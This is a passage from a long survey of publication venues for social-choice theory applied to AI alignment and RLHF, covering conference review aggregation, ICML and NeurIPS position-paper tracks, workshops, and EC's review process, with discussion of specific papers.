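The median would help theorists only if most of the community valued their kind of work. Suppose that 60% of reviewers would give a paper with excellent proofs and no experiments a 7, and the other 40% would give it a 3. If all three of a paper's reviewers came from the minority, the method would change their 3s to 7s. With the percentages reversed, a paper with three sympathetic reviewers would have its 7s changed to 3s. A paper's scores would then depend on the majority's taste rather than on which reviewers it happened to get. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a conference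 could fit separate functions for groups such as theoretical and applied researchers, but they leave open how to compute them efficiently.

Applied to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, the method matched 79.2% of the conference's choices when it accepted the same number of papers, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been rejected. Technical quality and significance strongly affected the fitted recommendations. Relevance mattered mainly at the extremes, so a paper lost a lot if reviewers thought it irrelevant but little if they thought it slightly off-topic. This is consistent with the NeurIPS reviews of voting papers, in which most reviewers who doubted a paper's relevance to the conference still recommended acceptance.

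We can't use the IJCAI data to test the opening example about experiments, because the review form had no separate score for them, only for originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality. In 2013, AAAI asked reviewers to score experimental and formal analysis separately and gave them detailed instructions for turning the scores into a recommendation. Many reviewers ignored the instructions, so telling reviewers how to weigh criteria may not protect theory papers at other conferences either.

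In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2023) challenged the assumption that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores. They proved that without this assumption, the method satisfies none of the three axioms as stated, for any finite *p* and *q*. If the axioms are revised to cover criteria scores as well as recommendations, the method again satisfies consensus and efficiency, but still not strategyproofness.

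In a one-criterion version of their counterexample, Reviewers 2 and 3 both score paper *a* 3 on the criterion and recommend a 2, while Reviewer 1 scores paper *b* 2.99 and recommends a 3. Since *f* can't map 2.99 to a higher recommendation than 3, and two reviewers outweigh one, it changes Reviewer 1's recommendation to a 2. If Reviewer 1 raises the criterion score to 3.01, the conflict disappears and the recommendation stays at 3. If the recommendations of *b*'s other two reviewers are 2 and 3 after *f* is applied, this change raises the paper's median from 2 to 3. A form that allows only whole numbers would rule out so small a change, but moving a criterion score by one point could have the same effect.

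Barceló and colleagues also doubt that the median is a good choice even when reviewers agree on the criteria. A paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 has the same median as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. They proposed an axiom requiring the second paper to rank strictly higher, and proved that no continuous method satisfies it together with consensus and strategyproofness.

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a conference can use their method even if the assumption fails, since only the theorem depends on it. But the theorem was the main reason to prefer *p* = *q* = 1. The assumption is also least believable for papers that cross fields, because their reviewers often disagree about how significant a result is, as well as how much significance should count. AAAI's organisers reportedly used the method in 2022 to find reviews whose recommendations didn't match their criteria scores. This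 is safer than replacing the recommendations, because an area chair can look at a flagged review and decide that nothing is wrong with it.

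## Position-paper tracks as a route for arguments without experiments

Some papers on alignment contain neither experiments nor new theorems. In their paper on social choice, Conitzer and colleagues set out the questions that AI developers face when the people giving feedback disagree, and explained what voting theory offers on each. ICML published it in 2024, the first year the conference ran a separate track for position papers, which argue for a course of action rather than report a new result.

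### What counts as a position paper

Kiri Wagstaff wrote in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* that reviewers would judge papers mainly on whether they made a compelling argument that deserved more discussion in machine learning. ICML kept much the same standard for 2026 and added that reviewers needn't agree with the position. The eight criteria for 2026 include significance and clear writing, as in the main track, but not new results. Reviewers also consider whether the authors take a clear position, support it, cite the relevant literature, answer a credible opposing view, say who should do what next, and are likely to start a civil discussion. The 2024 list had six criteria, and the two additions are probably the opposing view and the next steps.

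ICML also wants a position to be non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives. It isn't clear what would falsify the claim that social choice should guide alignment. One candidate is a finding that models trained under very different voting rules behave almost identically, since developers could then ignore the choice of rule.

A technical paper with a recommendation attached doesn't qualify as a position paper. ICML discourages "technical papers that have a minor persuasive element", such as one arguing that everyone should use its authors' new algorithm. NeurIPS may reject a position paper that clearly fits another track, and in 2026 it asked authors to explain in up to 250 words why their paper suited the position track. NeurIPS treats submitting a paper to both tracks as a double submission and may reject it from every track without review. It also doesn't let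 authors switch tracks later.

So a theorist who has a proof but no experiments usually shouldn't choose the position track. Ge and colleagues, for example, proposed a voting rule that developers could adopt, so their paper is technical under these rules. It belongs in the main track, where NeurIPS now has a Theory type. The position track suits someone who wants to argue that the field is asking the wrong question or should adopt methods that others have already analysed.

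ICML's position-paper track is small and didn't grow in its second year. ICML (2024) counted 75 accepted position papers and ICML (2025) counted 73, while the main track grew from just over 2,600 papers to 3,260. The fact sheets give acceptance rates for the main track (27.5% and 27%) but only totals for position papers. The organisers expected similar rates in both tracks, according to the copy of the 2024 call in MyHuiban's *Conference Information*. If the rates were similar, ICML received about 270 position papers each year.

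### The argument for social choice

The social choice paper has twelve authors, including four people from philosophy departments, four computer scientists, a mathematician, and researchers from the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, which both release open language models. It draws on discussions at a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Few readers would have known all these fields, so the paper explains both RLHF and Arrow's theorem from the beginning.

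Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is about methods for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If a method works for any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then it must copy one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that the last requirement should be relaxed, so that other options can affect how a pair is ranked. Many methods then become possible, and someone has to choose among them.

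Developers have to decide whom to ask before they choose a method. They have mostly recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest sampling the people a system will affect, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting those people elect representatives.

Feedback should also take a form that is easy to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Comments in a text box meet the first two conditions, but developers in 2024 had no good way to train on them. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for people and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about their values.

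The proposals for combining feedback are more concrete. In a simple version of RLHF, one person ranks several answers and developers train the reward model on that ranking. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank the same answers and merging the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. Developers could also train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, run it for a representative sample of simulated people, and combine the predicted ratings. They could even do this for each user question and return the answer that wins the simulated vote.

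Conitzer and colleagues also discuss which axioms matter most for chatbots. One such axiom, independence of clones, requires that adding a near-duplicate of one option not change whether some other option wins. In the earlier example of five people judging three chatbot answers, all five rank *c* directly below *b*, so the two are clones. A Bradley–Terry fit would put *a* first without *c*, but adding *c* moves *b* ahead. Chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers, so this failure could be common.

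Raters may also exaggerate to move the average rating closer to the one they want. Conitzer and colleagues note that taking the median instead removes this incentive, as it does when a conference combines reviewers' recommendations.

Later technical papers contain several of these ideas. Xiao and colleagues advised replacing several people's labels with the majority label before fitting, which is a simple version of the jury proposal. Hollender and Kraiczy treated principles as voters, an approach Conitzer and colleagues had suggested might suit systems trained on written principles. Kim and colleagues measured how much a group could gain by misreporting its preferences.

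It is hard to say how much of this the position paper caused. It already cited Ge and colleagues, so their work was under way before it came out. Gölz and colleagues also drew on social choice theory, but theorists were studying distortion in voting long before anyone applied it to RLHF.

The paper has at least become teaching material. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote it, presents it in the RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, shortly after two older works that cast doubt on preferences themselves. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer. Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, which may make preferences impossible to measure.

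### Whether there are preferences to combine

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that ICML accepted as a spotlight that year, raises a similar doubt. It argues that researchers should find out whether raters' responses express preferences at all before asking how to aggregate them.

Behavioural scientists have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion about. People also form preferences on the spot, influenced by whatever the question brings to mind, and different people read the same question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives rewording, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. When responses fail every consistency test, developers would drop them or fix the question. They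 could give less weight to responses that pass some tests, and aggregate those that pass them all.

Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed two RLHF datasets and found that the inconsistency skewed in a particular direction, so it would not average out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% is most informative when compared with the result of removing the same number at random.

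Another kind of experiment provides similar evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some may have had a real preference but not been paying attention when the swap happened, but a rate this high suggests that many of the preferences were weak.

If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, axioms are somewhat less compelling, because a rule that respects every unanimous preference in the data may sometimes be following five careless clicks. The theorem of Ge and colleagues would still be true, but developers would learn less from it about what people want.

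Better measurement doesn't remove the need for a voting rule, though, because people with stable, well-considered preferences still disagree. Choosing whose responses to drop also determines whose votes count. Conitzer and colleagues had already discussed giving some raters more weight, which violates anonymity, the axiom that the result must not change if two voters swap ballots. They had also asked whether the "true" values behind inconsistent answers exist, and whether someone could abuse corrections for inconsistency to discard inconvenient feedback. If people rating in a second language gave less consistent answers, for instance, filtering for consistency would reduce their share of the vote.

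Some apparent noise may also come from forcing people to pick one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports a small study in Malaysia in which 20 people judged responses to 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. They could select more than one response, and most often did. For 79% of the prompts, more than one response had majority support. A method that keeps only the most popular response discards others that most raters also found acceptable. With so few participants, the 79% is not a reliable estimate for other places, but it supports Conitzer and colleagues' point that the form of the question matters.

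ICML now requires position papers to include an "Alternative Views" section. The 2024 paper doesn't have one, and the measurement objection would be an obvious candidate for it. ICML set up the track for exchanges like this one. The exchange took two years, and the reply included data, so a position paper can include experiments.

### The NeurIPS pilot

NeurIPS started its own track in 2025 and was much more selective. *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports that the track received 657 submissions and rejected 140 without full review. The two chairs rejected papers if they had trouble following the argument or if the title didn't state it. They also rejected what they called "semi-technical" papers, whose authors urged the community to adopt their own technique and offered benchmark results as evidence.

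NeurIPS (2025) received 657 position-paper submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals. It accepted 40, about 8% of the remaining papers and 6% of all submissions.

| Conference | Position papers accepted | Main-track papers accepted | Position papers as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 75 | Just over 2,600 | 2.8% |
| ICML 2025 | 73 | 3,260 | 2.2% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 40 | 5,290 | 0.8% |

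The organisers said they had deliberately chosen few papers so that they could give each one more attention, including new kinds of presentation and help reaching a wider public. They acknowledged that this meant rejecting papers with high scores. They wrote that some excellent papers weren't the best fit because they required specialised expertise "that might limit broader engagement". This gives theorists reason to worry, since an argument about voting rules can easily require such expertise.

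The process had other drawbacks for unfamiliar work. NeurIPS replaced rebuttals with a survey of authors, citing research showing that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to bullying. Area chairs could read the survey answers, but authors couldn't clear up misunderstandings with reviewers. Discussion with a reviewer had resolved such a misunderstanding about the 2020 axioms paper. About 35% of reviewers were also unresponsive, so decisions came late and some authors missed the deadlines for submitting elsewhere.

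The main track accepted 24.5% of its papers that year. A particular paper wouldn't necessarily have had three times the chance there, because the two tracks had different criteria. But a theorist whose paper suited both would have needed a strong reason to choose the position track. Theorists with a pure argument had less choice, since main-track reviewers would have looked for a result. ICML looked like the better option for them because its organisers had planned for similar acceptance rates in both tracks.

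### What changed in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) reversed several of these decisions for the track's second year. It restored the discussion between authors and reviewers, moved the track onto the main track's timetable, and said it would work towards more consistent acceptance rates across tracks. It also put more weight on how well authors argue and less on whether a topic is likely to prompt debate.

Many people had perceived a bias against technical topics in 2025. The organisers thought this was partly because authors had submitted papers that belonged in the main track, but they accepted that the reviewers may have leaned towards certain kinds of expertise, so they recruited reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. This should help an author whose argument depends on a theorem, although reviewers who know voting theory are scarce in that pool too. Authors could also state their discipline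 or method when submitting, to help the organisers find suitable reviewers.

In *Soliciting self-nominations for area chairs for the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track*, Lu, Rügamer and Lazar (2026) invited experts from a diverse range of disciplines, not only machine learning. As a rule of thumb, they expected eight to ten peer-reviewed publications, including three to five as last author. In machine learning the last author is usually the senior researcher, but theorists and economists often list authors alphabetically, as Conitzer and colleagues did, which is why William Zwicker comes last. Someone with a long career in social choice might therefore have too few last-author papers. Lu and colleagues allowed for such cases by letting strong candidates who did not meet the criteria explain why they were qualified.

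The other big change was that NeurIPS required people to write the papers themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. In a post about enforcing the rule, NeurIPS (2026) reported that it was rejecting 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total, without review. For another 123 submissions, it asked for evidence, such as a version history, that people had developed the substance without AI.

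The organisers had run about 970 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and classifies each one. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers, compared with 8.2% of the position papers from 2025 and 2.1% of a sample from the 2026 Evaluations & Datasets Track. To reduce false alarms, the organisers repeated the analysis with shorter passages and took account of what authors had declared. One likely reason for the difference between tracks is that a position paper may need no dataset or experiment, so a language model can generate an entire text that looks like a position paper.

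The rule covers the writing, not the research behind it. For example, Hollender and Kraiczy's use of GPT-6 to complete a proof would have been allowed as long as they wrote the paper themselves. The organisers objected mainly to the burden on reviewers, who would have to check fluent text that might not match what its authors meant.

NeurIPS scheduled its position-paper decisions for 24 September 2026, but by late November it had not reported on its blog how many it accepted. If it accepted them at the main track's 2025 rate, the number would be about 240, six times as many as in the pilot.

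### Whether the tracks give this work a hearing

Conference acceptance also matters more for a position paper than for a technical paper. In October 2025 arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their preprints, announced that its computer science section would take position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Acceptance at a workshop generally isn't enough. A theorist can post a new proof on arXiv right away and get comments while a conference reviews it, but can't post a position paper there until it has been accepted. NeurIPS turned down 456 of the position papers it considered in 2025, and any that weren't already on arXiv would have needed acceptance at another venue before they could be posted there.

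Accepted position papers are part of the main programme. ICML published Conitzer and colleagues' paper in the same volume of proceedings as that year's technical papers. *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the position papers separately but shows that several were presented as oral talks, including one arguing that AI safety should prioritise the future of work. The chairs of ICML's main programme and position track announced the 2026 awards together.

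An argument like Conitzer and colleagues' gets serious consideration in the position-paper track, probably more than it would have received in the main track. ICML didn't publish the reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer asked for experiments, but reviewers had little reason to under the track's criteria.

Papers that combine a theorem with an argument about what developers should do are harder to place. A main-track reviewer may find the argument too speculative and suggest the position track, much as a reviewer in 2015 suggested AAAI or IJCAI to Procaccia and Shah. Reviewers there may then reject the paper because the theorem makes it technical. Authors can avoid this by writing two papers, but that leaves the theorem less motivated and the argument less well supported.

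The tracks may also do little to change who reviews theory in the main programme. ICML exempts position papers from the rule that submissions must supply a reviewer. This makes it easier for philosophers and economists to take part, but a position paper on voting then doesn't automatically add a reviewer who understands voting.

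## Workshops as a first venue

A theorist can send a workshop an unfinished proof, or an argument that suits neither the main track nor the position track. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes NeurIPS workshops as informal one-day meetings for discussing work in progress. Organisers should find enough reviewers to give every paper three reviews while assigning each reviewer at most three papers, about half an ICML reviewer's load. Workshop papers are non-archival, so authors can still submit the same work to a conference or journal.

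Workshop reviewers also tend to be more lenient. In 2024 the ICML workshop Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment took papers of four to eight pages. In the call for papers, the organisers told reviewers that they leaned towards accepting papers unless they had glaring technical flaws or ethical problems. They asked reviewers to assess papers even outside their own field, and promised to look more closely at those cases before deciding. Authors couldn't reply to the reviews, but the lenient standard made a misreading less likely to get a paper rejected.

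### Berkeley and the meetings that followed

Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday organised Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI) at UC Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023. The meeting's page lists 27 people, including social choice theorists such as William Zwicker and Marcus Pivato, and people who worked on language models, such as Nathan Lambert and EleutherAI's Hailey Schoelkopf. The most direct result was the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, since nine of its twelve authors are on the list.

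Lambert described the meeting in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert had worked on reward models for a long time but had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics studied the same problems, and went to Berkeley mainly to talk to particular AI researchers. This is one person's account, but it is a clear example of a workshop introducing theory to a practitioner who wasn't looking for it.

Paul Gölz and Nika Haghtalab are also on the Berkeley list, and they published their distortion results with Yang in 2025. Gölz had co-written a paper on social choice and language models before the meeting, so they might well have done this work anyway.

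The same three organisers have held a meeting every year since. The first was at ECAI, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024. Heitzig (2024), in *Save the date 19+20 October*, reported about 40 registered participants. Eric Pacuit joined the organisers for the next one, which SC4AI held in Detroit in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The latest, in February 2026, took up an afternoon at the Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26 @IASEAI (UNESCO building)* lists six talks of 30 to 40 minutes, ranging from relaxed versions of Arrow's axioms to fair clustering.

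The scope has stayed broad, covering RLHF with many raters, written constitutions for AI systems, mechanism design, and formal ways of representing values. The organisers welcomed existing work as well as new results for Santiago, and extended abstracts as well as full papers for Detroit (Holliday, 2024, *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25*).

A second series, the Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms, started at AAMAS in 2024. Pivato (2024), in *Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms (SCaLA-24) at AAMAS 2024*, forwarded its call for papers to the SC4AI mailing list, commenting that the call didn't mention AI ethics or safety but that such papers would presumably be in scope. Armstrong (2025), in *Second Call for Papers for Workshop on Social Choice and Learning Algorithms*, invited both early explorations of new ideas and finished projects for the 2025 meeting at IJCAI.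 The 2026 topics, listed in *About the Workshop*, include RLHF.

Neither series has met at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A theorist at these workshops can expect reviewers and listeners who know what the Borda count is, but will meet fewer people who train models.

### Workshops at the machine learning conferences

Social choice has usually been one topic among many at machine learning conferences. The call for ICML's 2024 workshop *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* listed computational social choice alongside robotics, cognitive science and six other topics. Lirong Xia, who had been publishing on voting at NeurIPS for a decade, was one of the workshop's seven organisers, and Ariel Procaccia was an invited speaker.

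Only one of those organisers, Thomas Kleine Buening, stayed on for 2025, when Anca Dragan, who is on the Berkeley list, joined the team. Of the 68 papers in the programme of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, only a handful have titles that suggest social choice or game theory, such as *Selective Preference Aggregation* and *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. Most of the others are about training methods, personalisation or evaluation.

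The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at NeurIPS is closer to the subject, since it is about building AI systems for people whose values conflict. In 2024 it had nine organisers and more than 40 papers. One of the papers, *Policy Aggregation* by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), adapted voting rules such as the Borda count to choosing one policy for an AI system on behalf of several people. A policy specifies what the system does in every situation, so there are infinitely many, and nobody can rank them all. The paper instead uses the share of possible policies that a person likes less than a given one.

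The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop returned at ICML in July 2026, with four of the original organisers and five new ones. It invited philosophers, social scientists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and took position papers and work in progress. It had so many submissions that the organisers required a reviewer from each one, as ICML does. Under this rule, a workshop's reviewers have similar backgrounds to its authors. A paper on voting is therefore more likely at the workshop than at ICML itself to get a reviewer who knows the field, though most reviewers will still be from other fields.

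### Why theorems about elections may not apply to RLHF

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, gave theorists a list of the assumptions they would have to change. ICLR's 2024 workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models accepted the paper, which has definitions and arguments but no experiments. Its main comparison is this:

| | Elections | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
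| Options | A fixed, finite list | Endless prompts and responses, of which raters see a sample |
| Voters | A fixed group, often with complete rankings | Raters who may not represent the public and compare only some pairs |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Test | Axioms or distortion | How well the scores carry over to new prompts and responses |

Arrow's theorem, for example, assumes that people might rank the options in any order. But if responses differ in only one feature and everyone's reward is linear, each person ranks them either from lowest to highest on that feature or from highest to lowest. With an odd number of voters, a majority vote on each pair then always produces a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, so the impossibility disappears. With two features, people can rank three responses in any order (unless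 the three lie on a line), and the impossibility returns. In the workshop's abstract, Dai and Fleisig wrote that the differences prevent well-known results from "immediately applying". This wording is suitably limited, because some results do apply once someone has checked their assumptions.

They divide the problem into generalising preferences to new outputs and combining the preferences of people who disagree. Researchers on RLHF had worked almost entirely on the first. An axiom for reward models has to deal with both, so it must apply to scores instead of winners, and cover responses and voters that were not in the training data. In their version of unanimity, every voter has a set of weights $\theta$ and $f$ is the combined score. For a margin $\varepsilon$,

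$$\text{if } \theta \cdot (a - a') > \varepsilon \text{ for every voter, then } f(a) - f(a') > \varepsilon$$

whether or not anyone ever compared *a* with *a′*.

In the counterexample of Ge and colleagues, two thirds of the people had weights (1, 1), the rest had (−1, 0), and the fitted reward was about 0.47 times the first feature. This reward reversed a unanimous preference, but one too slight for anyone to mind. Both groups would prefer a new response at (−1, 3) to *c*, at (0, 0), the first by 2 points and the second by 1, yet the fitted reward places it 0.47 points below *c*. A fault that looks negligible on the compared responses can therefore be large on unseen ones, if the language model can produce them.

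Two of the other definitions have problems. Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency requires the score to favour *a* whenever the average voter's margin does. They say that this captures majority preference, but if three voters prefer *a* by 1 point and two prefer *a′* by 2, the majority favours *a* and the average favours *a′*. Their version of consistency says that if every sufficiently large subset of voters would lead the rule to favour *a*, then the whole population must too. The whole population is one of those subsets, so every rule satisfies this definition. Both definitions are easy to repair, and a round of conference reviewing with a rebuttal might have caught the problems.

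Dai and Fleisig also thought strategyproofness less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because RLHF involves many responses and one rater has little influence on the scores. Conitzer and colleagues, writing at the same time, gave more weight to voters' behaviour. Kim and colleagues later found that a group could gain under RLHF by jointly misreporting its preferences, which supports the view of Conitzer and colleagues more than that of Dai and Fleisig.

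In voting theory, distortion is the worst case over all the utilities that fit the ballots. If raters choose partly at random, almost any utilities could have produced the data, so Dai and Fleisig proposed averaging over the randomness. Their suggestion looks better with hindsight, because Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved their distortion bounds a year later in a model of this kind. Dai and Fleisig had thanked Gölz and Haghtalab for discussions, so the idea could have come from either pair.

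The paper doesn't seem to have appeared at a main conference, but theorists still use it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites it for the mismatch between a short list of candidates and the vast space of a model's outputs.

### What happened to the papers afterwards

The best paper at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop dealt with another difference on Dai and Fleisig's list, that developers hear from only a sample of people. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, imagines a society with too many people and issues to poll in full, so the decision-maker sees a random sample of person-issue pairs. To suit the whole society, a decision based on the sample needs to generalise, a problem that statistical learning theory already studies. Qiu proved that such decisions can generalise, and proved impossibility theorems like Arrow's. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence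 Research* has since accepted the paper. Its abstract makes the same claims as the workshop version's, in nearly the same words, and neither abstract mentions experiments.

Two other papers reached ICLR in 2026. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim and colleagues, was on the NeurIPS programme in 2025, presumably at a workshop, since ICLR does not take papers that another conference has published. It already included its experiments by then. Hollender and Kraiczy were on the programme of a meeting in Paris in February 2026, after ICLR's reviewers had read their paper. Kraiczy was also due to present it in May at the *Bellairs Workshop on Social Choice and Learning* (2026), which kept its afternoons free for work on open problems. Someone at one of these meetings may have prompted Hollender and Kraiczy's later revision of their theorem.

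None of the three papers began as pure theory at a workshop and added experiments before publication. Three papers can't establish a pattern, but these don't support the idea that a theorist has to add experiments before moving on from a workshop. Workshop papers aren't necessarily rough, either. *PAL* (Chen et al., 2024), which was presented at two workshops at the same NeurIPS, already reported tests on three datasets of its method for learning from people with different preferences.

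Other papers seem to have appeared only at a workshop. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) argued that an AI system could reflect different people's values at different times. For instance, if 60% of a group wants one thing and 40% another, the system could side with the minority in two decisions out of five instead of none. The preprint's original record lists no venue other than the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop.

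Workshops are also often not a paper's first venue. Specialists in computational social choice have their own workshop, COMSOC, which received a record 102 submissions in 2025. The organisers rejected four without review and accepted 70 of the other 98; a paper needed an average score equivalent to "accept" to get a talk (COMSOC, 2025). Of the 98 reviewed papers, 31 had already appeared in a peer-reviewed conference or journal and 28 were under review at one, so only 39 were new. Many theorists evidently use COMSOC to show finished work to people who will understand it.

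Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that NeurIPS workshops are not for work already published at machine learning conferences or for papers from the main NeurIPS programme. The 2026 calendar also made it hard to use a workshop as a fallback. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as the deadline for workshop papers, almost four weeks before the main track's decisions, and required workshops to reply to authors by 29 September, so most authors who wanted a fallback had to submit to a workshop before they knew whether the main track had accepted their paper.

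### Which workshops take place, and what they count for

Conferences also select workshops competitively. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, about 22%, slightly below the main-track acceptance rate for papers in 2025. None of the workshop titles listed for this December mentions social choice or pluralistic alignment. The closest in topic is probably *EconML: Economics for Machine Learning*, in Atlanta.

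The selection criteria may make it hard for a small field to keep a regular slot. Proposers have to explain why the workshop should happen now and how it differs from the hundreds that NeurIPS has already held. Being part of an existing series neither helps nor hurts a proposal. Organisers and their students can't submit papers to their own workshop. This hardly matters in a large field, but if a few senior people in social choice organise a workshop, the rule excludes some of the people most likely to submit.

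Workshop papers also leave little public record. NeurIPS publishes no workshop proceedings and lets organisers decide whether to put accepted papers online. This may suit researchers who avoid conferences that publish rejected papers, but it leaves much less evidence of how reviewers respond to axiomatic papers than there is at ICLR.

Institutions such as arXiv and ICLR give workshop papers little credit. arXiv generally doesn't count workshop acceptance as peer review for position papers, and ICLR requires new reviewers to have published at a venue on its list. Hiring committees are probably not much more generous, though it is hard to know. A theorist on the job market therefore has good reason to use the workshop to find readers and collaborators, and to submit the paper to a conference or journal as well.

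## The pull of economics-and-computation conferences, AAAI and IJCAI

A theorist who has tried out an idea at a workshop can send the finished paper to EC or AAAI instead of a machine learning conference. EC, the conference on economics and computation, has plenty of reviewers who work on voting and incentives, and AAAI has had a separate track for alignment since 2025. In 2015, a NIPS reviewer told Procaccia and Shah that people at AAAI or IJCAI would appreciate their voting paper much more, which was probably good advice. It is harder to follow for a paper on alignment, because the people who train language models are more likely to see it at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

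### How EC reviews theory

SIGecom's *Call for Contributions* for EC 2026 allowed up to 18 pages for the body of a paper, not counting the title page and references. NeurIPS allows nine pages and AAAI seven, though AAAI's two-column pages hold more text. Reviewers at EC and at the machine learning conferences may skip the appendix, but EC's 18 pages give a theorist room to put the main steps of a proof in the body, which reviewers have to read.

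EC's reviewers judge a paper's significance, originality, relation to earlier research, technical quality and exposition. The criteria don't mention experiments, though EC's topics include laboratory and field experiments. The topics also include "Social choice & voting theory" and "Economic aspects of neural networks and large language models". An axiomatic paper on RLHF therefore fits two headings at EC, but has no obvious one at the machine learning conferences.

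EC also tries to match papers with reviewers by method. Authors name other venues where they would consider submitting the paper, reviewers name those where they regularly submit and review, and an algorithm takes both into account. A theorist who names the main theoretical computer science conferences should be more likely to get reviewers who check proofs. A year earlier, SIGecom asked authors to choose one of four methodological tracks.

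Each paper gets at least two reviews in the first round. Papers that survive it get at least one more review, and only then may authors respond, so they cannot correct a misreading that gets a paper rejected in the first round. In 2026 authors had four days to answer reviewers' questions and correct factual errors, and SIGecom told them not to dispute subjective judgements or promise changes. This exchange is much narrower than the one at NeurIPS.

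EC is about as selective as the machine learning conferences. In 2026 it accepted 290 of 1,115 submissions, or 26% (Northwestern, 2026). Judging by the titles in SIGecom's *EC 2026 Accepted Papers*, only about four are close to alignment: *Contracting for Unobservable AI Safety*, *Friend or Foe: Delegating to an AI whose Alignment is Unknown*, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Ten other titles mention language models, often in connection with pricing, advertising or other economic questions. EC's reviewers are evidently open to papers on AI, so the small number on alignment may mean that few theorists send them there.

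### Publishing only an abstract

In economics, journal articles matter most, and some journals won't consider results that have already appeared in conference proceedings. EC therefore lets authors publish a one-page abstract of an accepted paper in the proceedings, with a link to the full text that they must guarantee for at least two years. They choose this option after acceptance, and every submission goes through the same review.

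Since 2025, authors have also been able to submit a paper to EC while a journal is considering it, unless the journal accepted it or asked for a revision before EC's deadline. If EC accepts the paper, they can have the reviews forwarded to a partner journal, which may save time. The partner journals for 2026 include *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review* and *Social Choice and Welfare*, and their editors can still reject the paper.

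The organisers use the abstract option to attract people from other fields. A notice on the INFORMS forum assured operations researchers that publishing at EC "does not interfere" with their journals if they choose the abstract. Abstracts are also free to publish, whereas ACM may charge a fee for a full paper if the authors' institution has no agreement with it.

The option doesn't help a theorist who wants to reach machine learning researchers, because a paper that EC has accepted can't go to another conference with published proceedings, even if only its abstract appeared at EC. An author who wants both audiences would do better to publish at NeurIPS first and then seek a nomination for "Highlights beyond EC", a plenary session for a few papers published elsewhere.

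### *Generative Social Choice*

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at EC in 2024, combines proofs with tests of a language model. The goal is to sum up what a large group of people think about an issue in a few statements that represent the group fairly. Voting theory usually starts from a fixed list of options, but here the options are all the statements anyone could write.

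Fish and colleagues use a language model to predict how a given person would rate a statement and to write statements that a given group would rate highly. They first prove what their method guarantees if the model does both perfectly, and then test how well a real model performs these tasks.

Fish and colleagues call the guarantee balanced justified representation. Suppose there are 100 people and five statements, each assigned to 20 people, so a group of 20 is large enough to deserve its own statement. The slate of statements violates the axiom if everyone in some group of at least 20 people would rate a certain statement, say, 5 or higher, but each of them is assigned a statement they rate below 5. This is weaker than it may sound, because the axiom is satisfied if even one member of the group is assigned a statement they rate at least 5. Fish and colleagues also considered a stronger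 version, which would rule out any case where the whole group could do better, but they show that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy.

The method queries the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, and sets those people aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

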